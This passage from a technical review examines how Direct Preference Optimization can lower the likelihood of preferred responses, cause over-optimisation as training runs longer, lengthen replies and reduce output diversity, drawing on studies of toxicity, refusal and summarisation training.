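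In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. But even a very large fall can be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to variants such as "yes".

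Training a model to prefer "No" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In the invented example below, the first coordinate represents how negative a word is and the second how common it is as a one-word answer. The vector for "No" is (1, 1) and the rejected token's is (1.5, 0), so the direction is (1, 1) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1).

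| Token | Starting probability | Vector | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | (1, 1) | +0.5 | −0.175 |
| Never | 0.1 | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | −1.425 |
| Yes | 0.3 | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | +0.825 |

The changes are per unit of step size, for a very small step. The last column subtracts 0.675, the average logit change weighted by the starting probabilities. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.25, which is the goal of DPO, but "No" still becomes less likely. The two words share most of their negative meaning, so the shared part cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from the other's, and the remaining direction favours "Yes".

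Razin and colleagues prove that a larger overlap between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors contributes to a steeper fall in the chosen token's probability. For longer responses, they prove that the similarity of the hidden states matters too. These theorems treat the hidden states as parameters that training can change freely, which isn't true of a real network, so they also tested the prediction. They defined a score for each pair,

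CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

where h_w is the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and h_l is the same sum for the rejected response. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses in the highest-scoring sets lost the most probability, while those in the lowest-scoring sets gained some. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier candidate explanation, didn't predict the fall.

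Their experiment on refusals is the one most like safety training. They generated two replies to each unsafe prompt with Gemma 2B IT or Llama 3 8B Instruct, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers. Because both models already refused most of the prompts, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which a separate reward model ranked. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on the test prompts. This can't be the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because no pair ranked a helpful answer above a refusal.

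The follow-up experiments support similarity between the responses as the cause. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates dropped again when the researchers kept more. Part of the benefit could come from training on less data, but a second comparison doesn't rely on the filter. When the researchers used "gold" replies, which were human-labelled and came from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop.

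*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for direct alignment methods and connects it to preference pairs with similar responses.

### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism is strongest when the rejected text is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. Suppose an update pushes down one token, which has probability p, with strength k. Its logit falls by k × (1 − p), and every other token's logit rises by k times its own probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gets the largest increase.

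The table shows this for four possible next tokens with k = 1. It includes only the downward push.

| Token | Before | After one push against D | After three pushes against D | After one push against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.806 | 0.951 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.037 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.023 |

After three pushes against D, A has gained 25 percentage points. D started with only 2% of the probability, so nearly all of that gain came from B and C, even though neither was rejected. A push against A instead spreads probability among the alternatives. This helps explain why it matters whether the rejected text comes from the model itself. A model usually assigns relatively high probability to its own samples, but may not do so for text from people or other models.

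Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains some. They describe the losses of the other options only as a trend, which is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few options. The analysis is more complicated for DPO because it also pushes the chosen response up. At the first token of a reply, both responses have the same context, so the squeezing terms cancel, but they no longer do once the two texts diverge.

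To see whether squeezing occurs in practice, the researchers ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 general preference pairs. Across the models, the chosen responses tended to become more likely at first and then less likely, which is direct evidence that the length of the run matters. Rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected responses also lost probability. To find where that probability went, the researchers recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen response. Over eight epochs, or 40,000 pairs seen, the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. When the supervised fine-tuning before DPO was longer, the other responses later lost probability faster, as the theory predicts for a more concentrated model.

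Squeezing could also cause repetition, because a more concentrated distribution makes it harder for sampling to break out of a loop. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a possible explanation for repetitive text, but their main experiments track probabilities rather than counting repeated phrases. The repetition they cite was reported in a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues, before DPO existed. A connection between DPO and repetition is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

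Later work builds on the same analysis. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the simple classifier to study DPO and notes that several of the effects also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and uses it to identify individual tokens whose updates are harmful.

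### How output can become longer

A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-text token. If training makes this token less likely, replies get longer. A model with a 25% chance of stopping after each sentence writes four sentences on average. If training lowers the end-of-text token's log-probability by 1 nat, that chance falls to about 9%, and the average rises to about 11 sentences. A model that continues past the natural end of its answer may repeat itself or drift off topic.

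DPO can directly suppress the end-of-text token. When two replies start with the same sentence, but the rejected one ends there and the chosen one continues, training makes the end-of-text token less likely at that point. A dataset that favours long answers contains many such pairs. The same could happen with toxicity pairs if the abusive replies are mostly short, because early endings would then appear mostly in rejected replies. But if the end-of-text token is already the most likely one at some position, the squeezing effect could make it more likely instead.

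This mechanism is an inference from the loss, since none of the experiments described here measured the end-of-text token separately. There is better evidence that outputs get longer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which responses kept getting longer during DPO training but stopped improving after a certain point. Rafailov's group also tested how well length alone predicted the reward implied by DPO, and found that it was a much better predictor in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the larger ones. Weak models may therefore rely more on such simple features. Recording the probability of stopping at the natural end of each reply would show whether suppression of the end-of-text token is responsible.

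### Is a falling likelihood always bad?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that chosen responses should become less likely under the usual training procedure. For responses sampled from the reference model,

average of [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative as soon as the model differs from the reference. Suppose the reference model gives a good reply and a bad reply a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, so the average change is −0.51, even though the model has improved.

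This identity is exact for samples from the reference model, but it doesn't cover chosen responses in general. In the example, the good reply became more likely. The argument applies to chosen responses when developers first fine-tune the reference model on them, because they then resemble its typical samples. In a summarisation experiment with Pythia 2.8B, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the chosen responses stayed above their starting likelihood.

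In the second paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the likelihood of the chosen summaries with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. As likelihood fell, the quality of the model's summaries first improved, then got worse.

These results are good evidence that a fall in likelihood isn't always a defect, but they don't show that a large fall is safe. When the identity applies, the average fall in log-likelihood equals the model's KL divergence from the reference, so a larger fall means the model has moved further. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues warn that DPO then favours text extrapolated from the data, which could cause overfitting. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the fall, since Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in one-token experiments on models trained without it.

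### Which mechanisms threaten toxicity training?

None of these experiments used pairs built specifically to contrast toxic text with harmless text, so we can only infer that their results apply to such pairs. Whether they do probably depends on how developers made the pairs.

Deliberately toxic rejected text should reduce likelihood displacement, because the two responses differ clearly. But it also makes preferences nearly certain, and the toxic text may be so unlikely under the original model that squeezing becomes stronger. Ranking a model's own samples has roughly the opposite risks. The rejected text is more likely under the original model, which weakens squeezing, but many pairs may contain two harmless or two abusive responses, which could increase displacement, as with the pairs of refusals that Razin and colleagues studied.

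Besides its short run, the GPT-2 experiment by Lee and colleagues had the unusual advantage that the chosen continuations were the text GPT-2 was already most likely to produce. Any probability squeezed towards that text would probably have gone to the chosen response or something close to it. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama on the same data, the chosen text was still what GPT-2, not Llama, was most likely to produce. Squeezing could therefore have moved probability away from the chosen text, which may have contributed to Llama's loss of fluency.

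Displacement could also explain the evasive replies in Kim and Lee's dialogue experiment. Vague replies fit almost any prompt, so displaced probability is likely to shift to them. Tracking the probability of stock phrases such as "I'm not sure what you mean" during training would test this explanation.

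## How soon does quality fall as training continues?

In experiments that followed DPO over time, output quality sometimes began to fall after about 23,000 pairs, a quarter of one epoch, and sometimes only after several epochs. The timing depends on β, the model, the data and how researchers generate and judge the text. These experiments measured the quality of summaries and chat replies. None tracked toxicity and coherence together over a long run, so researchers cannot yet tell when a detoxified model starts to get worse.

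### One epoch of summaries

The most systematic evidence comes from a 2024 study of over-optimisation by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, giving 63 combinations of model size, loss and β. Every model was first fine-tuned on the same task with supervised learning, then trained for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. At several points in the epoch, each model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won.

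Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Below a certain value of β, reducing it further raised the KL divergence and made the summaries worse. Within single runs, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a small β did best after the first quarter of the epoch, then lost quality while their KL divergence kept growing.

A quarter of this epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps at a batch size of 128. The learning rate reached its full value at step 150, so the best checkpoint came about 30 steps after warm-up ended. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the true peak could have been somewhat earlier or later.

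The smallest model declined most. At the same β, it reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. GPT-2 medium, which Lee and colleagues used for their toxicity experiment, is smaller than any of these models, so their short training run may have mattered a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the compute to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the advantage of size continues beyond that.

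A drop of a few percentage points between two checkpoints could easily be chance. With 256 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the researchers trained each combination only once. The overall pattern is much more convincing because it recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with a curve that Gao and colleagues had earlier found for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model:

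R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve starts at zero when d is zero, so R is easiest to understand as the gain in quality over the starting model. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which shrinks as d grows. It reaches zero at

d_best = e^(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b × d_best. Beyond that distance, quality falls.

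The table uses invented constants, a = 11.93 and b = 5, with the gain in percentage points of win rate.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 20.0 |
| 36 | 6 | 17.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.2 |

For any positive a and b, the formula gives 85% of the maximum gain at half the best distance and 61% at twice the best distance. If the curve is right, stopping too early by a given factor therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

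The data support a rise and fall with distance but don't establish this exact formula. Although its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The formula also has no term for time. Two runs can reach the same KL divergence after very different numbers of steps, so a developer can't use the formula to choose a run length without measuring how quickly KL divergence grows.

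### Chat models over longer runs

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, with six settings of each. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, which could already follow instructions. They trained the models for up to one epoch, in batches of 32, on UltraFeedback (62,600 pairs of chat replies) and on a larger private dataset that included some safety examples.

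To measure quality, they gave the models 433 prompts and used a separate reward model to score the replies. They compared each score with the score of a competitor's reply, mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted the difference into a win probability:

win probability = σ(score of the trained model's reply − score of the competitor's reply)

In the DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, win probability fell after about 1,000 steps (32,000 pairs, or just over half an epoch of UltraFeedback). The best models usually had a moderate likelihood for the chosen responses and a moderate gap. So, as in the summarisation experiments, replies were better when the likelihood of the chosen responses fell slightly and worse when it fell a lot.

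Chat quality and factual recall may peak at different times. Shi and colleagues found that models scored higher on two sets of factual questions when the chosen responses were more likely. That likelihood tends to fall during DPO, so a model's answers to factual questions could be getting worse while its chat replies are still improving, which a single win rate would not show.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) followed DPO over longer training in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained several models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a version of UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1 and a batch size of 64. After every epoch, they used Llama 3 70B to compare each model's replies to 805 prompts with its replies before DPO.

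In every model tested, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. If the version of the dataset used has about 62,600 pairs, even two epochs would cover about 125,000, counting repeats. That is about five times as many as the models in the summarisation study were trained on before their quality peaked.

Several differences could explain the later decline. Barla and colleagues trained small added matrices with about 0.5% to 1.5% as many parameters as the model, which may limit the damage per epoch. They also generated text by always choosing the most probable token, while Rafailov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where a token with a probability of 2% appears about 2% of the time. If DPO moves some probability to poor text, sampling will reveal it sooner, because the most probable token can remain good after less likely ones have become worse.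 None of these experiments varied the decoding method to test this.

Barla and colleagues also propose an alternative that trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favours text on which they agree. With enough models, its win rate levelled off instead of falling. However, with three models, each trains on only a third of the pairs in an epoch, so some of the apparent stability at a given epoch may come from shorter training rather than from combining the models.

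### Training statistics and warning signs

Training loss predicts output quality poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between DPO loss and win rates. Preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, predicted win rates no better. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relationship with win rates, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

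One reason is that researchers compute both statistics on fixed pairs of responses, so a model can get better at telling the two responses apart while the text it generates gets worse.

Barla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tracked held-out loss over several epochs. The checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses often went with better replies. Stopping at the lowest loss would probably have ended those runs too soon. Monitoring the quality of generated text during training seems feasible, although they argue that developers can't do it. Their own evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of training.

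This matters for the GPT-2 toxicity result, because Lee and colleagues also used held-out loss to decide when to stop training. Their final model scored well on toxicity and perplexity, but we can't tell whether the text would have been better after 3,000 pairs or 12,000.

Shi and colleagues suggest two other statistics, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among those tokens:

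H = −(sum of p_i × log₂ p_i)

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all ten are equally likely. The second statistic is the total probability of the ten tokens, which falls when the model gives more probability to the many thousands of other tokens.

The example below uses invented probabilities and three tokens instead of ten. The entropy calculation first rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

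| Situation | Token in the chosen response | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | All other tokens | Entropy of top three | Total of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| After moderate training | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| First warning sign | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Second warning sign | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.53 | 0.70 |

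In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first, while the chosen responses lost some of their lead over the alternatives. Entropy later began to fall, often at about the same time as win probability peaked. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens that people don't prefer becoming dominant, as in the third row. This is consistent with the squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland, which would also concentrate probability on a few tokens.

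Some hinge-loss runs declined differently. Their entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so sampling picked unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues suggest that this can make a model switch to another language mid-reply. That is plausible, but their evidence for the decline is a lower win probability, not a count of such errors.

Both statistics take little compute, since they need only the model's next-token probabilities. The evidence that they work comes mostly from comparing curves by eye. In further runs with different data and settings, Shi and colleagues saw no significant decline where entropy hadn't fallen, which is encouraging. But they don't report how often the statistics would give a false alarm or miss a decline.

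Toxicity training also makes entropy harder to interpret. If an obscenity was the most probable next word and DPO suppresses it, the entropy will change even if the model still writes well. Measuring entropy on harmless prompts would avoid most of this problem.

### Longer replies

Growing reply length is another possible sign of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues note that Park and colleagues (2024) saw DPO models' replies keep getting longer after their quality had stopped improving. If the preferred replies in a dataset tend to be longer, a model can learn to write longer replies without improving their quality.

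Correcting for length doesn't prevent the decline. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with an extra term that Park and colleagues had designed to discourage long responses. The model's win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the extra term may have made the fall worse. Length is therefore only one of the features DPO can exploit.

Models may learn to favour length early in training. At every model size Rafailov and colleagues tested, the length of a response better predicted the change in its log-probability when the KL budget was small, which means the model could change less from its starting point. Replies could therefore become longer well before the model learns subtler differences between good and bad text.

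Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the average length of replies and the likelihood of the chosen responses (−0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the larger one). This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because they compared length with likelihood, not with training time.

Answer length can also distort measurements of when quality peaks. Many LLM judges rate longer answers higher, so a model's win rate could keep rising after its replies have become rambling. Quality would then have peaked earlier than the win rate indicates.

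### Why these figures don't give a safe limit

The table puts the run lengths on a common scale, but two of the figures are estimates. The one for Barla and colleagues is based on the assumptions that each epoch had 62,600 pairs and that the decline began no earlier than the end of the second epoch. Kim and Lee trained for five epochs and got their best DPO model after two. They used about a tenth of a dataset of 160,000 dialogues and reserved 60% for preference pairs. If the 60% refers to that tenth, and a fifth of the pairs went to validation, they had at most about 7,700 training pairs. Two epochs would be about 15,000 pairs, or fewer after discards.

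| Study and model | Learning rate | Pairs seen | What happened at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-2 medium | 0.000001 | About 6,000 | Held-out loss stopped improving and the run ended |
| Kim and Lee: Llama 2 7B | 0.00003, added matrices only | At most about 15,000 | Best DPO model out of five epochs |
| Rafailov and colleagues: Pythia 6.9B, small β | 0.0000005 | About 23,000 | Best win rate in most runs |
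| Shi and colleagues: Command R 7B, some DPO and IPO runs | 0.000005 or 0.00001 | About 32,000 | Win probability began to fall |
| Barla and colleagues: models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.00001, added matrices only | Probably over 125,000 | Win rate dropped after the first few epochs |

The figures describe different events, so they don't show that 6,000 pairs are safe and 32,000 are too many. The GPT-2 run ended at 6,000 pairs because of its held-out loss, and there are no results from a longer run. The figures for Llama 2 and Pythia mark the best of a few checkpoints, while the Command R figure marks the start of a decline. The figures also count a pair again each time a model sees it. Kim and Lee's model had seen each of its pairs twice by the end of the second epoch, while the Pythia models saw each pair only once.

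The learning rate also makes the comparison harder. Multiplying it by the number of steps gave a rough upper limit of 0.0015 on how far GPT-2's weights could move. For Pythia, the limit after a quarter of the epoch is only about 0.00005, because the learning rate was low and most of the steps were warm-up. GPT-2's weights could therefore move about 30 times as far after about a quarter as many pairs, yet its perplexity on WikiText-2 barely rose. Neither the number of pairs nor the possible movement of the weights predicts which model will lose quality first.

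The effects of a given weight change and of β differ between models. Kim and Lee's best DPO model used β = 0.9, while the early peak in the Pythia runs occurred with the smaller values. The data also matter. Telling steered toxic text from ordinary text is much easier than ranking two good summaries of the same post, so a model may learn to do it within a few thousand pairs and gain little from further training.

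KL divergence is a better common scale than training steps or preference pairs because it measures how much the model's output distribution has changed. But no single KL value is safe in every experiment either, because the best distance in the fitted curve depends on a and b, which vary between experiments.

### What is known about toxicity over a long run?

Rafailov and colleagues come closest to testing safety over long training in a small appendix experiment. They trained Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues with DPO and SLiC, using several values of β. The relationship between KL divergence and GPT-4's judgments again showed signs of over-optimisation. This makes it less likely that the decline is specific to Pythia or to summaries. But they report a win rate and no toxicity score, so a lower win rate could mean that the replies had become abusive, evasive or less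 helpful.

Kim and Lee measured toxicity, coherence and evasiveness in the same models, but their main results compare the finished models and don't give separate scores for each epoch. The DPO model they selected after two epochs had already become less coherent and more evasive in ordinary conversation, so choosing the best checkpoint didn't avoid the damage in that experiment. We don't know whether the damage began in the first few hundred steps or near the end of the second epoch, or how much worse the model became by the fifth.

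Both Yang and colleagues and Li, Yong and Bach also allowed runs of several epochs, but their toxicity and perplexity results are for the models at the end of training. The results therefore can't show whether perplexity rose steadily, or whether most of the fall in toxicity came before most of the rise in perplexity. Ren and Sutherland followed DPO for eight epochs, but tracked the probabilities of responses to general prompts.

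Judged quality on summaries and general dialogue rose and then fell as training continued, while toxicity and fluency were measured separately at the end. Extending this pattern to a long run on toxicity pairs is an extrapolation. Quality would probably fall eventually, because the loss is the same and the decline has appeared with several datasets and model families. The timing is much harder to predict. GPT-2 might decline later than usual on its own pairs, since the preferred text is what it was already most likely to write, or sooner because it is small.

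It is also uncertain how toxicity changes as training continues. It could keep falling as the margin grows, or level off once few toxic continuations remain. It could even rise again if training shifts probability from the chosen responses to harmful text, as happened when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of similar refusals. A low toxicity score late in a run wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, because vague text also scores low.

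The missing experiment would take fairly little work or compute. Lee and colleagues have published their code and preference pairs, and two full epochs at their batch size would take about 12,300 steps, roughly eight times as many as the original run. A researcher could save the model every 3,000 pairs and measure toxicity on the challenge prompts, along with coherence, repetition and evasiveness in longer replies to harmless requests. GPT-2 doesn't follow instructions well, so testing evasiveness would require a second model that does. Training each model with several random seeds and recording its KL divergence would show whether toxicity stops falling before the text gets worse, and whether this order is the same in both models.

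## Does the output become less varied?

DPO often makes output less varied, but how much depends on the model and its earlier training. When Li, Yong and Bach trained six models on toxicity pairs alone, wording became less varied in four and very slightly more varied in the other two. The study didn't measure variety of meaning. In Olmo 3's post-training, the DPO stage removed 4% of the base model's variety of meaning in one version and 23% in another, while supervised fine-tuning removed more in both.

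### Variety in words and in meaning

A researcher can look for variety among several answers to one prompt or among answers to different prompts. A model that tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one has little variety within that prompt, even if its answers to other prompts differ widely. A model that opens every reply with "Great question" has lost variety across prompts. Stock evasive replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean" reduce both kinds of variety, because they fit almost any prompt.

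Lexical and semantic diversity can also diverge. "The bus was late" and "Our coach didn't arrive on time" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. Distinct-n measures only the words. To measure meaning, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. For a set of replies to one prompt,

embedding distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies

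The distance is 0 if all the replies have the same embedding and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different meanings a set of K replies contains. A researcher puts the cosine similarities in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ_i × log λ_i)

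If the replies form groups, with identical embeddings within each group and zero similarity between groups, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the replies. The score is then 1 if all the replies are in one group and K if each reply is in its own group.

Removing toxic text also reduces variety. Developers want that loss, but harmless kinds of replies may disappear too. In the invented example below, a model writes 12 replies to one prompt, and A, B and C are harmless replies with unrelated meanings.

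| Replies | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Vendi score of harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO: 3 similar insults, 3 each of A, B and C | 0.82 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the insults disappear: 4 each of A, B and C | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C disappear too: 12 of A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The overall scores fall in both of the last two rows, although the model in the second row has lost nothing of value. Scoring the harmless replies separately distinguishes the two models.

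### Training on toxicity pairs alone

Li, Yong and Bach write that diversity fell most in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Distinct-2 fell from 0.801 to 0.756 in Llama 2 7B, and it also fell in Aya-23 and Llama 3. But BLOOM 7.1B's scores for one-, two- and three-word sequences all rose slightly, even though it was about as large as the others and the researchers also trained it with QLoRA. So neither size nor QLoRA can fully explain the losses.

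The lost variety probably doesn't come from repetitive loops, because perplexity rose in the DPO-trained models. *Goodtriever* (2023), which describes a detoxification method based on retrieved examples, treats low perplexity combined with reduced diversity as a sign of repetition.

Reducing toxicity doesn't have to make wording less varied. *DExperts* (2021) adjusts a model's next-token probabilities as it generates text, using one additional model trained on harmless text and another trained on toxic text. The method outperformed earlier ones at reducing toxicity and fully preserved distinct-n. A version that used only the toxic model lost some diversity.

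Yang and colleagues trained four models on the same toxicity pairs and generated text with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. This gives only one continuation per prompt, so their outputs can't be used to measure how much continuations of the same prompt vary.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed evidence on semantic diversity comes from general-purpose training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from one base model and three lines of training. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

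The researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 across 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, fiction and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
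|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think line had less diversity than the Instruct line before DPO. Relative to those starting levels, the Instruct line lost more than a third of its diversity during DPO and the Think line lost about a tenth. The gap is smaller in relative terms than in absolute terms, but still large.

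The 23% average also hides big differences between tasks. These are the embedding distances for the Instruct line:

| Task | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 |
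| User requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 |

For news summaries, the DPO stage alone removed more than half of the base model's diversity. That may be fairly harmless, since good summaries of one article should have similar content. In the other four tasks, which are more like ordinary conversation, supervised fine-tuning removed roughly half to two thirds of the base model's diversity, and DPO then removed another 2% to 16% of it.

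Lexical diversity often rose while embedding distance fell. Karouzos and colleagues measured lexical diversity with a length-corrected version of distinct-n. During the Instruct line's DPO stage, this score rose from 0.43 to 0.53 for news summaries, while embedding distance fell by two thirds. The model was using more varied words for increasingly similar content. In the Think line's stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 at the end, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The lexical score may have risen partly because the base model repeated itself more.

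This weakens the evidence from toxicity pairs. BLOOM's distinct-n rose slightly, but its outputs may still have become less varied in meaning. In other models, where distinct-n fell moderately, variety of meaning may have fallen much more.

Quality can also improve while variety falls. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines, yet an LLM judge picked their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is a clear improvement for someone who wants one good story, but the loss of variety might matter more to a site that publishes thousands.

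Replies can contradict each other even when their embeddings are similar. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that estimates whether one reply implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the replies imply each other, 1 means neither, and higher values mean contradiction. On contested topics, the final Think model scored 1.04, so its replies still contradicted each other slightly on balance, while the Instruct model scored 0.95. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of opinions or just incoherence.

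### Is the data or the method responsible?

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three stages with different data. For supervised fine-tuning, the Think line used about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line used about 2.2 million from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when diversity disappears, and that no training method has a fixed effect on it.

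The comparison supports this, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model after that model had completed the same stage. Instruct had therefore already lost most of its diversity, and it then recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Broader data probably helped, but some of the recovery could come from retraining a collapsed model on any different data.

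The preference data also differed. The Think line used about 200,000 pairs and the Instruct line about 260,000, including multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. The gap between 4% and 23% could therefore come from the starting models, the preference data or both. Training each starting model on each set of pairs would separate these causes.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the starting models. They suggest that DPO's updates were small in the Think line because both responses in a pair were close to what the collapsed model would write, but they didn't measure the updates. The Olmo developers also paired a large model's answers with a small model's, so a loss of diversity in the model being trained wouldn't make the two responses more alike. It seems more likely that DPO removed little diversity because the starting model had little left.

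The choice of training stages also affects diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

Writing out the reasoning might also have narrowed the final answers. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in the Think models and report that diversity didn't recover, but their scores show an exception for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, and it also rose on both news tasks. Summary quality fell sharply, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. On the other language tasks, the changes were small.

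### Lost errors and lost good answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers. To separate this benefit from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, first for all 16 replies and then for only the correct ones.

For example, suppose training reduces the distance among all replies from 0.30 to 0.10 and the distance among correct replies from 0.20 to 0.08. The total drop is 0.20, and the drop among correct replies is 0.12. So 60% of the total drop comes from correct replies becoming less varied, and the remaining 40% comes from removing errors.

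| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
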